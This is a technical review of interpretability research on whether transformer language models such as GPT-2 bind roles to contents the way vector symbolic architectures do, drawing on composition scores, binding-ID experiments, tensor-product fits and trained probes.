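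In the Pythia models, the deletion destroys most of the ability to predict text. It raises the loss by 8 to 10 nats, while guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of 10.8 nats. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the two main directions of the positional signal instead eliminated slightly more of the copying gain (87.9%) and raised the text loss by less (6.5 nats). The evidence for a special role in copying is therefore much stronger in GPT-2 than in Pythia.

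The result also limits the VSA analogy. A VSA with random vectors spreads every symbol across all the dimensions, so losing two of 768 would remove about 0.3% of each symbol. Removing two random directions from GPT-2 does similarly little harm. But GPT-2 depends heavily on these two particular directions, so at least some of its information isn't spread out this way.

### Why raw composition scores looked noisy

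Wang's coefficient is the same score that *Talking Heads* found too noisy to identify heads known to interact in GPT-2. One reason is that a channel one direction wide has little effect on a whole head's score. Another is that nearly half of all pairs in the census score above chance, so a pair that really communicates is hard to pick out by its score.

A third reason is the weighting by strength, which lets a few strong directions dominate the score even if the rest of the two subspaces barely overlap. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore replaced it with the projection kernel, which ignores strength:

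PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

The first principal angle is the smallest between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. The projection kernel is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. For random pairs of 64-dimensional subspaces in GPT-2, it averages 64²/768, or 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Dividing the projection kernel by 64² gives the value C² would have if all the directions were equally strong.

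One test compared how well each measure picked out, from GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the 36 with known roles in the two-name task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The projection kernel also had the higher average in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B. For value composition in GPT-2, however, three other similarity measures scored higher than the projection kernel.

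The two scores agree well across all pairs, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations fall to between -0.25 and 0.19. The links that appear on a map therefore depend heavily on which score is used. For example, the composition score is often higher for heads many layers apart. This may partly explain Wang's finding that linked heads are typically five layers apart, compared with four for all possible pairs.

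Head 4.11 stands out on both measures for its connections to induction heads. In Wang's map, it is the strongest key-composition writer to all five induction heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found the same kind of link in Pythia models, where heads that attend in the induction pattern have higher key-composition scores with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layer do.

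*Talking Heads* found no single part of head 4.11 that stood out, probably because a previous-token head has to pass on which of thousands of possible tokens came before. That takes many directions, each adding a little to the score of the whole head. Splitting a head into parts works better for a signal like inhibition, which needs only one direction.

Head 4.7, which attends almost entirely to its own position, also stood out in the projection kernel analysis. Its value matrix reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and its output matrix writes to directions that many later heads read. Yamagiwa and colleagues don't know what the head adds by relaying this information, since the residual stream already carries it forward.

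### Finding subspaces from activations

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, looked for separate channels using only activations rather than weights. They divided the stream into perpendicular subspaces, reasoning that features can safely overlap if they never occur together but otherwise need to be nearly orthogonal. For instance, the previous token can't be both "the" and "under", but any previous token can occur at any position in the text. All the possible previous tokens could therefore share one subspace, with positions in another.

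A toy model that compressed 40 features into 12 dimensions behaved this way. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one from each group present at a time. After training, features in the same group overlapped, while those in different groups were orthogonal.

To find such groups in a language model, they rotated the stream's coordinates and split them into blocks. They adjusted the rotation to bring each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each block, and merged blocks that still shared a lot of information. After layer 4 of GPT-2 small, separate subspaces represented the current token, the previous token, the position and the general topic.

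For a quantitative test, they replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from another text and measured the effect on the model's output. In five tests based on known circuits, they measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is near 1 if a single subspace accounts for the whole effect and 0 if all contribute equally. It averaged 0.71 for their subspaces, 0.56 for subspaces built from sparse autoencoder features and 0.21 for random ones. The 0.71 is probably somewhat too high, because they chose the method's settings using the same tests.

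They also applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B, using prompts that falsely stated that Max Planck had won the Nobel Prize in Literature. A 256-dimensional subspace affected whether the model gave the answer it had learned in training, and a separate 64-dimensional subspace affected whether it repeated the prompt's false answer.

Replacing one kind of information mostly affects one subspace, which suggests that GPT-2 stores different kinds of information in different subspaces. The angles between the subspaces aren't evidence for this, because the method makes the subspaces perpendicular by construction. If GPT-2 does organise its residual stream this way, near-orthogonality matters mainly between groups of features, and vectors within a group can overlap much more than random symbols in a VSA.

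### Permitted channels and actual signals

A map made from weights shows which channels a model could use, which Wang calls potential connectivity. It doesn't show traffic, Wang's term for whether those channels carry anything on a given text. A channel may carry nothing because the writing neuron is inactive, or because the writing head attends to a position that has nothing relevant to copy. For most of the map, Wang measures only potential connectivity.

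Franco and colleagues traced the signals that GPT-2 small uses on individual prompts. Their circuits average 154 signals for the two-name task, 81 for prompts that require comparing years and 28 for prompts that require choosing a pronoun's gender. These counts aren't directly comparable with Wang's 1,051 links, because they treat text positions separately and include signals from embeddings and MLP blocks. But they suggest that a given text uses only a small part of the connections the weights allow.

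The map can also miss channels the model uses. The coupling coefficient gives little weight to a head's weak directions, but in Pythia-160M, the directions that mattered most to attention were often among the weakest. A strong signal along one of these directions can determine where a head attends without noticeably raising the coefficient. A high coefficient is therefore a reason to test a connection by intervening on it, but the model may also use connections with low coefficients.

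## Whether attention binds contents to roles

Each of GPT-2's attention heads multiplies everything it copies by a fixed matrix, which is also how the MBAT scheme binds contents to roles. This suits roles that are the same in every text, such as "the previous token", but it doesn't explain how a model links Alice to Paris after reading that Alice lives there. For such links, experiments (mostly on larger models) have found tags added to vectors and pointers to positions, neither of which is binding in the VSA sense.

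### A matrix for each role

Knittel and colleagues describe the value matrix W_V as unpacking a vector from the stream and the output matrix W_O as repackaging it. Suppose the stream at an earlier position contains a vector v. A head with OV matrix M that attends there adds a multiple of Mv to the current position, and a second head with OV matrix N adds a multiple of Nv. If Mv and Nv are nearly orthogonal, a later component can detect which head copied v.

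Gallant and Okaywe use matrices this way in the variant of MBAT that gives each role its own matrix:

M_actor(the + smart + girl) + M_verb · saw + M_object(the + gray + elephant)

This sum has a large dot product with M_actor · girl and a near-zero one with M_object · girl, so a reader can tell that the girl did the seeing.

The clearest candidate for such a role in GPT-2 small is "the previous token", which head 4.11 supplies. After the text "A B", the stream at B's position contains e_B + M·e_A, along with whatever other components have added. When A appears again, an induction head compares it with B's position, and the relevant part of the score is

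e_Aᵀ · W_QK · M · e_A

This score has to be large when the two tokens match and small when they don't, so W_QK·M must act roughly like the identity matrix on token vectors. The induction head's QK matrix therefore unbinds the token by approximately undoing the previous-token head's OV matrix.

Wattenberg and Viégas use the same formula for a layer that adds to each token information about what came before it. Besides the low rank of a head's output, they list two differences from textbook matrix binding. Transformers contain nonlinear steps such as LayerNorm, and nothing guarantees that the heads' output matrices are nearly orthogonal to one another or far from the identity. If a head's OV matrix were close to the identity, it would copy information almost unchanged, and later layers couldn't distinguish the copy from information about the position's own token.

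Wattenberg and Viégas also predict that if the stream represents toxic content with a vector v, and a head copies it as Mv, a sparse autoencoder should list v and Mv as separate features. They call these "echo" features. Subtracting Mv to make the model less toxic might then fail, because v would still be there. If a single linear map related many such pairs, that would be strong evidence for matrix binding, but they proposed this test without running it.

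### Two people in one vector

Knittel and colleagues illustrate binding with a vector that describes two people. Suppose the first is a tall doctor and the second a young pilot. Each trait is a random unit vector of 768 numbers, M₁ and M₂ are random orthogonal matrices, and the record is

r = M₁(TALL + DOCTOR) + M₂(YOUNG + PILOT)

1. To ask about the first person, multiply by the inverse of M₁. This gives TALL + DOCTOR + M₁⁻¹M₂(YOUNG + PILOT), where the last term resembles no known trait.
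2. The dot product with TALL is 1, give or take 0.06. With YOUNG it is 0, give or take 0.07.
3. Multiplying r by the inverse of M₂ instead makes YOUNG and PILOT readable and hides the other two.

Knittel and colleagues then suggest comparing the first people in two records by unbinding both records with the inverse of M₁ and taking their dot product. This doesn't work when M₁ is orthogonal, because multiplying both records by the same orthogonal matrix leaves their dot product unchanged. If the second record describes a tall chef and a young pilot, the first people share one trait and the second people share two, so the comparison gives about 3 instead of 1.

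An attention head could avoid this problem, but only because it discards all but 64 dimensions of its input. Suppose all the traits lie in one 64-dimensional subspace, and the head keeps only that subspace after unbinding. The first person's traits survive in full. Unbinding leaves the second person's traits pointing in unrelated directions, so on average only a twelfth of their squared length survives. The comparison then gives about 1.2, though with more noise because the traits share fewer dimensions.

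### Does Mc₁ + c₂ resemble M⁻¹c₁?

We can check the claim by Knittel and colleagues that Mc₁ + c₂ is similar to M⁻¹c₁ by taking the dot product of the two. The part of the dot product that comes from c₂ is noise, which leaves Mc₁ · M⁻¹c₁. If M is orthogonal, its inverse is its transpose, and

Mc₁ · M⁻¹c₁ = c₁ · M²c₁

The result depends on how closely c₁ resembles itself after two applications of M:

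- For a random orthogonal M, c₁ and M²c₁ are unrelated, so the result is 0, give or take 0.036.
- If M turns every vector by 90 degrees, two applications reverse it, and the result is -1.
- If M is its own inverse, the result is 1. But then M⁻¹c₁ is the same vector as Mc₁, so the statement adds nothing.

Knittel and colleagues require only that M isn't the identity, so a small rotation also gives a positive result. But binding needs an M that moves typical contents to nearly orthogonal directions. If M turns every vector by 10 degrees, Mc₁ still has a cosine of 0.98 with c₁.

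None of the paper's experiments depends on this error.

### Roles fixed in training and roles chosen at run time

In most VSAs, the role is a vector, like the content, and the system can choose both while it is running. *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures* (Hiratani and Sompolinsky, 2022) treats binding as a quadratic function, in which each entry of the result is a weighted sum of products of one entry from each vector. In matrix binding, by contrast, the matrix M is fixed and only the content varies.

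GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each with its own OV matrix, and these matrices multiply when one head copies what another has written. The matrices and their products may be enough for roles like "previous token". But a model has no matrix for an unfamiliar name in its input, so it can't use the name as a role in this way. In a VSA, any content can serve as a role, as DOLLAR does in the question "What is the dollar of Mexico?"

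To bind vectors at run time, a network would only need some way to multiply two vectors that both come from the text. Hiratani and Sompolinsky found that a random quadratic function works as well as carefully designed ones when many bound pairs are summed, so the network wouldn't need a particular formula.

Attention does this when it compares queries with keys. Without the softmax, the output of a head before W_O would be

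Σ_j (q·k_j) v_j = (Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ) q

where q is the query and k_j and v_j are the key and value at position j. The matrix in parentheses is a sum of outer products, which is exactly Smolensky's tensor product, with keys as roles and values as contents. Multiplying it by a query retrieves the values whose keys resemble that query.

This answers the objection about fixed roles well, but only for reading. The product q·k_j is a single number, so it changes how much of a value the head copies but not the direction of the copy. The head writes the value to the stream through its own fixed transformation, which is the same whichever query retrieved the value. Instead of storing the matrix in parentheses, GPT-2 keeps a separate key and value for every position, so each key is linked to its value by their shared position.

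### Approximate recovery without an inverse

An MLP block's output matrix, like a head's OV matrix, has no inverse, so exact unbinding is impossible in both cases. The MLP matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so there are at least 2,304 independent ways to change the activations without changing what the block writes.

A reader can still recover the contents approximately if there are few of them. If the write vectors are random and equally strong, a reader with a threshold halfway between 0 and 1 can identify which of a block's 3,072 neurons were active when at most about 12 were. It can't identify them when many neurons are active at similar strengths.

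Suppose a head maps GPT-2's 50,257 tokens to random directions in its 64-dimensional space. If it copies two tokens with equal weight, each of them will nearly always match the result better than any token it didn't copy. With four tokens, this happens only about half the time. The copied tokens can therefore be reliably identified when a head puts almost all its attention on one position, but not when it spreads its attention evenly over a long text.

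Wattenberg and Viégas similarly point out that a low-rank matrix preserves the contents whose length it leaves nearly unchanged. Training could therefore have placed the contents a head needs to copy inside the subspace it reads.

### Attention as soft unbinding

*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) gives the fullest version of the VSA reading of attention. In this reading, a token's key represents the role it plays, such as subject or object, and its value represents the content that fills the role. A query specifies a role, the attention weights retrieve the matching content, and the residual stream adds up the results.

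The unbinding is "soft" because attention returns a softmax-weighted mixture of values. If the key that matches the query scores 5 higher than each of 99 others, its value gets 60% of the weight. If it scores 10 higher, its value gets 99.6%. Dhayalkar therefore expects attention to behave most like a VSA when keys for different roles are nearly orthogonal, attention is concentrated on few positions, and normalisation keeps the vectors' geometry consistent. Real heads often behave less like one because they have several functions at once or spread their attention widely.

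Dhayalkar proposes this account but reports no experiments. The account attributes some reasoning errors to failures of binding. For example, a model might confuse two variables because their roles and contents aren't separate enough. These errors are well documented, but other faults could also cause them.

Dhayalkar suggests three measurements that could test the idea: how well a role cue recovers its content, how quickly recovery worsens as more pairs share a vector, and how closely a known VSA operation fits what a head does. Dhayalkar also proposes new components, including heads with built-in binding operations and a separate memory that stores bound pairs, but doesn't build them.

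### Tags on names and attributes

A more direct approach is to give a model a short text and change its internal vectors. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked which city Bob lives in. Their hypothesis was that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the vectors for each name and country:

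- vector at the k-th name = name + b_E(k)
- vector at the k-th country = country + b_A(k)

To answer the question, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the tags in LLaMA 30B. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

| Change to the vectors | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
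|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Exchange both, using random directions of the same length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Swapping one set of tags made the model link Alice to Thailand and Bob to France, and swapping both sets restored the original links. This is strong causal evidence that the model uses the tags to link names to countries. The tags also transfer between tasks. In texts with three name-country pairs, tags estimated from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.88 for tags from the name-country task itself and 0.31 for random tags.

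Despite the name, binding IDs are not binding in the VSA sense. A name plus a tag still resembles the name, as in a bundle. If we added up all the vectors in the example, we would get

Alice + b_E(0) + France + b_A(0) + Bob + b_E(1) + Thailand + b_A(1)

This sum would be the same if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. Adding a tag works in a transformer only because each name and country has its own vector at its own position in the text. A VSA that stores the whole text in one vector needs multiplication to record which name goes with which country.

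The tags also differ from VSA roles because the model can't use arbitrary vectors as tags. In the random-direction test, the changes had no effect. Valid tags lie in a continuous subspace, where combinations of tags also work as tags, but the model has trouble distinguishing tags that are close together. This subspace is more like the small space that GPT-2's heads use for list positions than a set of nearly orthogonal symbols.

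Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in all sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models, and exchanging the tags worked more reliably as models got larger. They did not test GPT-2. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method, which they call direct binding.

### Positions, names and pointers

Later studies have mostly interpreted the tags as records of order. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes work from 2024 that proposed that the first pair in a text gets the first "order ID", the second pair gets the second, and so on. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model's middle layers form the order signal at the positions of the entities, and later layers move it to the end of the text, where the model uses it to retrieve the answer.

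This method becomes unreliable in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that they combine it with two others. In one example, the original text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second text says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers copied the stream vector at the end of the second text into the model's run on the first. The answer depends on what that vector contains:

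| Mechanism | What the vector identifies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair in the list | jam |
| Lexical | the pair with Ann in it | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" | pie |

With 20 pairs, the positional signal determined the answer at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. The signal was spread over neighbouring positions there, and the models relied more on the other two mechanisms. A combination of all three predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) found the same weakness in the middle of the list when it tested the positional account in Gemma-2-2B.

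Of the three, the lexical mechanism is closest to a VSA. When the model reads "Tim loves tea", attention can copy Tim to tea's position, which then contains roughly tea + M·Tim. A later query for Tim matches the copy and retrieves tea. The matrix M still stands for a fixed role, something like "the person in this clause", but Tim acts as a role chosen at run time. Again, the two words stay together because they share a position.

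The model reads left to right, so attention can't copy "tea" back to Tim's earlier position. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model instead uses the reflexive mechanism, first retrieving a pointer to Tim and then following it to the name.

### Changing a link

If the contents of two boxes are swapped, a VSA can update its record by subtracting the old pairs and adding new ones. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found that language models handle this differently. In their texts, a rabbit is in Box R, a sock is in Box S and a toy is in Box T. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model has to identify what is in R.

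They copied stream vectors between runs on slightly different texts to trace where the answer came from. Information about the object came directly from its original mention. Information about the exchange entered separately and had its main effect at the end of the text. The models apparently do not change the original pairs and, when the question is about R, look up S instead.

One group of heads in Gemma-2 9B determined which box the model looked up. Oh and Demberg replaced only these heads' attention patterns with those from a text that required looking up the other box. This raised the logit for "rabbit", the object in the other box, by 6.79. In a control where the box stayed the same and only the objects differed, the logit for the other text's object rose by 0.26. These heads therefore carry a location rather than an object, as a pointer does.

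38 of the model's 672 heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. The signals appeared in both queries and keys in Gemma models, but mainly in keys in Llama models.

### Who did what to whom

Sentences also assign grammatical roles, which look more like the fixed roles of MBAT. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters represent which of two people acted on the other, for example whether the doctor treated the nurse or the reverse. A linear probe identified the actor from the stream at the end of the sentence with about 98% accuracy. When the probe could use only the directions that the Jacobian lens matches to words, accuracy fell to 57-59%, slightly worse than with a random subspace of the same size.

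A VSA would produce this pattern, because a bound vector resembles neither its content nor its role and so shouldn't resemble any word. But a tag orthogonal to the vocabulary would produce it too.

A further test partly separates these explanations. If the stream contains M_agent · doctor + M_patient · nurse, exchanging the roles changes it by

(M_agent - M_patient)(nurse - doctor)

This change depends on the two nouns, so a probe trained on other pairs of people may not detect it. An added tag meaning "the first person named is the agent" would be the same for all pairs. When Dawlah and colleagues tested their probes on a new pair, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28%. This result is evidence against a universal tag there, but it isn't good evidence for matrix binding either, which predicts about 50% for unrelated nouns. The paper attributes the reversal to the probing setup.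 At the person's own position, accuracy on new pairs was 59-64%, so at least a small part of the role signal there is shared across nouns.

The word-related directions sometimes matter. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten most active ones at the person's position reduced accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions did little damage specific to those questions. Qwen3.6-27B showed no comparable effect. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on the role questions also fell, but the control questions weren't equally difficult, so the result is hard to interpret.

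### Training a model of GPT-2's size to bind

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models with GPT-2 small's architecture from scratch on short puzzles. Each puzzle shows one example of the pattern ABA or ABB with arbitrary tokens, and the model has to complete a second example with the same pattern. Three heads in an early layer represented the pattern regardless of the tokens. The models represented the second example's two tokens in separate subspaces, one for role A and one for role B, similar to the slots of matrix binding.

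Li and Webb propose that the middle layers then rotate these subspaces by an amount that depends on the pattern, so that the right token ends up in the directions the output reads. This would go beyond MBAT, whose matrices don't depend on the input. Their probes support part of the account. A probe trained on one pattern and tested on the other always followed the token's role in layers 0 to 4 and the correct answer from layer 7 on. But a head that copied the right token into the output directions would produce the same change, so these probes don't establish a rotation.

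Li and Webb also trained models on lists of two pairs followed by a question about one of them. Adding the difference between the average "first pair" and "second pair" vectors at the question switched the answer to the other pair in every case, even for tokens not used to estimate the averages. This difference vector is another added tag, and its effect depended on the training data. When each token could appear only as an entity or only as an attribute, and the test reversed these assignments, the switch worked 44% of the time. With a vocabulary of five tokens, it worked 23% of the time.

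An MLP network with no attention also learned to use such tags, and switching the tags worked every time. Attention therefore isn't necessary for this kind of tagging, at least in five-token puzzles where the network receives all the tokens side by side. Li and Webb don't yet know how the MLP network does it.

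## Fitting symbolic codes to a model's activations

Researchers can write a symbolic code for a text and measure how closely a language model's activations match it. Such codes account for most of the variation in how several models represent simple sentences. One large model kept working after researchers replaced its vectors for the input with vectors computed from a code. Others have trained a network to translate activations into VSA codes. Their evidence is weaker, because the network can learn to supply answers that the activations don't contain.

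### Fillers, roles and a learned map

A tensor product representation is Smolensky's sum of outer products, with a filler (the content) for each role:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

To find out what fills role 1, we multiply T by an unbinding vector u₁, whose dot product is 1 with r₁ and 0 with every other role:

T·u₁ = f₁(r₁·u₁) + f₂(r₂·u₁) + … = f₁

Unbinding is exact whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so the roles, like write vectors, don't have to be orthogonal. A good fit to this kind of code is therefore not evidence that a model's vectors are nearly orthogonal.

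T is a table of numbers, while an activation h is a single vector, so the fit needs a linear map between them:

h ≈ W·vec(T) + b

Here vec(T) lists the entries of T in one column. Training adjusts the fillers, the roles, W and b to bring the right-hand side as close as possible to the activations. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) introduced this method for recurrent networks.

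For any one role, W·vec(f ⊗ r) is a linear function of f, so we can write it as a matrix M_r times f. For "the actor will see the chef", the fit becomes

h ≈ M_subject · actor + M_verb · see + M_object · chef + b

This is the form of MBAT that gives each role its own matrix. The method therefore tests for matrix binding within a single vector, but it does not require the learned matrices to be orthogonal or invertible.

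### Simple sentences

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted such codes to the vectors that models produce for sentences like "the actor will see the chef". They used every combination of 77 occupations as subject, the same 77 as object, and five verbs, which gives 29,645 sentences. For language models, they took the last layer's vector at the full stop, by which point the model has read the whole sentence. They also tested embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for uses such as search.

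On sentences not used in the fitting, R² (the share of the variation the fit accounts for) was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models. It was 0.71 for Qwen3-8B, 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B and 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B. The fit uses only the words, so the remaining variation in these language models, roughly a quarter to a third, must come from particular combinations of words or from imperfect fitting.

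These numbers test addition more than binding. The fits to language models give each filler 256 dimensions, and there are only 82 fillers, so the filler vectors can all be linearly independent and each role's matrix can send each filler to any vector. This makes the fit as flexible as a table with a separate vector for each of the 159 pairs of word and role. A high R² means that the activation is approximately the sum of a part for the subject, a part for the verb and a part for the object, but it doesn't show that "chef" as a subject has anything in common with "chef" as an object.

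A better test leaves some noun-role pairs out of the fitting. Zhang and McCoy removed every sentence with any of seven nouns as subject or seven others as object. Predictions for "professor" as a subject then had to rely on sentences with "professor" as an object and sentences with other subjects. The average R² was 0.95 on sentences containing the missing pairs, compared with 0.97 on other new sentences. This is good evidence of systematic binding, but they ran the test only on embedding models and small recurrent networks.

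The template also always makes the subject the second word and the object the sixth, so a code for grammatical roles and a code for word positions would fit equally well. No sentence has an adjective, a second clause or a passive verb, so these remain untested. Zhang and McCoy chose fixed structures to be confident about which contents were present, and they leave variable structures to future work.

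### Four methods from one fit

Zhang and McCoy's main claim is that the same fit explains several methods that researchers use to study language models.

In an additive analogy, "the doctor will see the patient" minus "the doctor will help the student" plus "the lawyer will help the student" should give "the lawyer will see the patient", because everything except the change from doctor to lawyer cancels out. Offsets computed from the fit matched or beat those computed from the activations.

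A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as the subject, from an activation. Probes are usually trained, but Zhang and McCoy built one without training it. They approximately inverted W, unbound the subject role and compared the result with every filler. For EmbeddingGemma, this probe identified the subject 100% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a trained probe. For ModernBERT, the figures were 90% and 99%.

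The sparse autoencoder has one feature for each pair of word and role. It reconstructed Qwen3-8B's activations with an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.71 for the fit it was built from. Reconstruction is evidently a much easier test, because the autoencoder receives the activation itself and can give each feature any strength, whereas the fit predicts the activation from only the list of words.

Activation patching copies a vector from the model's run on one sentence into its run on another. Zhang and McCoy used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the model should add "linguist". They calculated the replacement vector by adding the fitted difference between two subjects, rather than taking it from a second run. The effects correlated with those of ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher in all three language models. Patching probably has little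 effect at most combinations of layer and position with either method, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. But the average error was also small, at most 0.0014 on the scale of the patching score.

The patching result shows that the models respond to the fitted differences as they do to real ones. But none of the four derivations distinguishes binding from a table of 159 unrelated vectors. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the probes' success is evidence that roles share filler representations, but W is flexible enough to map two unrelated vectors to the same filler.

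### Replacing the model's own vectors

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, fitted codes to seven language models, including the largest GPT-2, using lists and more varied sentences as well as a fixed template. To check what a full stop's vector contains, they trained a separate network to reproduce the whole sentence from it. They then gave that network the fitted vector instead of the real one.

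When sentences had a fixed subject-verb-object structure, the network reproduced every one from the fitted vectors. For more varied sentences, roles based on a word's distance from the start and end of the sentence worked much better than grammatical roles. The activation at the full stop therefore seems to encode mainly word order, and an apparent "subject" role in a fixed template may just mean "second word". Flexibility alone can't explain the good fits, because on lists a scheme with 301 roles did substantially worse than one with 12.

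They also withheld pairs of fillers and roles when fitting language models. If a model stored each pair as a separate item, a fit would place the words from the missing pairs no better than chance, which is one in six when three pairs are missing. The fits to the vectors of full stops did substantially better than that. This matters because a full stop's vector has to represent several words and their order at once, which added tags like binding IDs can't do.

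On varied sentences, the reading network often did better with the fitted vectors than with the model's own. McCoy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has the structure but encodes it noisily. This also means a fitted code can be cleaner than the representation it imitates, so accuracy after a replacement doesn't directly measure the structure in the model's own vectors.

As they point out, reading full stops with a new network doesn't show that the language model uses the structure. They therefore replaced GPT-OSS-20B's vectors for the variable part of its input, at every layer and token, and let the model answer from the replacements. The six tasks covered arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. Average accuracy never fell by more than 2.4 percentage points.

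Next they edited parts of the code. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. The model then behaved as if the sentence had described polite economists. Across 31 kinds of edit, the output changed as intended in 90% of cases on average. When they edited only the vectors of the word in question, changing the word usually worked almost as well, but moving it to another role worked much less well, so information about structure is apparently spread over several tokens.

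This is the strongest evidence that a language model can use role-filler codes. However, the best roles came from a parser the researchers wrote for each task, with labels such as "second letter in the list that is the value of x". The replacement vectors therefore contained an analysis of the input that the model normally has to compute. McCoy and colleagues say they don't claim that networks compute tensor products, only that the finished representations have this structure.

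### Translating activations into VSA codes

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, worked in the opposite direction, from activations to symbols. They gave each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 entries, all +1 or -1, and bound these vectors by multiplying them entry by entry. The examples below come from a revised version of the paper.

For an analogy such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico : peso", the code is

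sign(DENMARK ⊙ KRONE + MEXICO ⊙ PESO)

The language model reads everything except the last word. The method then has three steps:

1. Take the last token's stream vectors from the second half of the layers, group them into five clusters and add up the clusters' centres.
2. Feed the result to a three-layer network with 55 to 71 million parameters, trained to produce the analogy's code.
3. Unbind the code with concepts from the prompt, such as MEXICO, and compare the result with all 2,996 concepts. Any cosine above 0.1 counts as a detection.

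The threshold is strict for random vectors of this length, since 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from zero.

The best average cosine between the network's output and the correct code was 0.89, for Llama 3.1-8B. When Bronzini and colleagues shuffled the activations first, it was still 0.50, probably because of how they form the codes. When two random ±1 vectors are added, half of the entries are zero. If the code sets those to -1, three quarters of its entries are -1, and a network that always outputs -1 gets a cosine of 0.5 and 75% of the entries right. Both figures match the shuffled baseline exactly. The trained network got only about 6% of the entries wrong, compared with 25% for the baseline.

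### Better retrieval than the logit lens

For testing, Bronzini and colleagues reworded the analogies in the form "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". They compared three ways of finding the missing word: the model's own top prediction, the logit lens applied to the middle and later layers, and their probe.

| Model | Cosine with the correct code | Model's top token is correct | Logit lens finds the word | Probe finds the word |
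|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium (355 million parameters) | 0.87 | 27% | 30% | 69% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.86 | 37% | 41% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.89 | 35% | 47% | 89% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 0.88 | 52% | 59% | 89% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.88 | 53% | 71% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout (109 billion) | 0.89 | 8% | 77% | 87% |
| Average | 0.88 | 35% | 54% | 83% |

The logit lens found no relevant concept in 30% of cases, and in 57% of those cases the probe still returned both "Mexico" and "peso", or their equivalents. The probe did worst on GPT-2-medium, where it found nothing in 22% of cases and only the example pair in another 6%.

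The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 395,944 analogies, chooses from only 2,996 concepts and can represent words that the model splits into several tokens. The logit lens is not trained for this task and chooses from the model's whole vocabulary. The probe's better performance shows that a trained decoder recovers more than an untrained one, but it provides little evidence about whether the model's vectors resemble VSA codes.

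A gap between the probe and the model's own answers doesn't prove hidden knowledge. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores two options. It always gives the first a 0, and gives the second -2 when the first is right and -1 when the second is right. The model always picks the first option, but its scores show which one is right. Something similar happened with Llama 4 Scout. Its top prediction was a blank space 76% of the time, but the missing word was among its top five tokens in half of the cases, and the logit lens recovered it in 77%.

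### What the trained network may add

For GPT-2-medium, the logit lens does barely better than the model itself, while the probe finds the word more than twice as often. The model may represent "peso" in a form that the lens can't decode, or the probe's network could have learned the answer in training. The test sentences are worded differently from the training sentences but contain the same pairs of words. If the activations indicate only "Mexico" and "a currency", a network that has repeatedly seen Mexico paired with peso can supply "peso" itself. The network has about 15% as many parameters as GPT-2-medium, which should be plenty for memorising such pairs.

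*Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports that a probe scored 0.86 to 0.89 on three kinds of number-comparison tasks when applied to an untrained model. The model can't have learned to compare numbers, but the result is consistent with the probe learning a value for each number from its token's identity.

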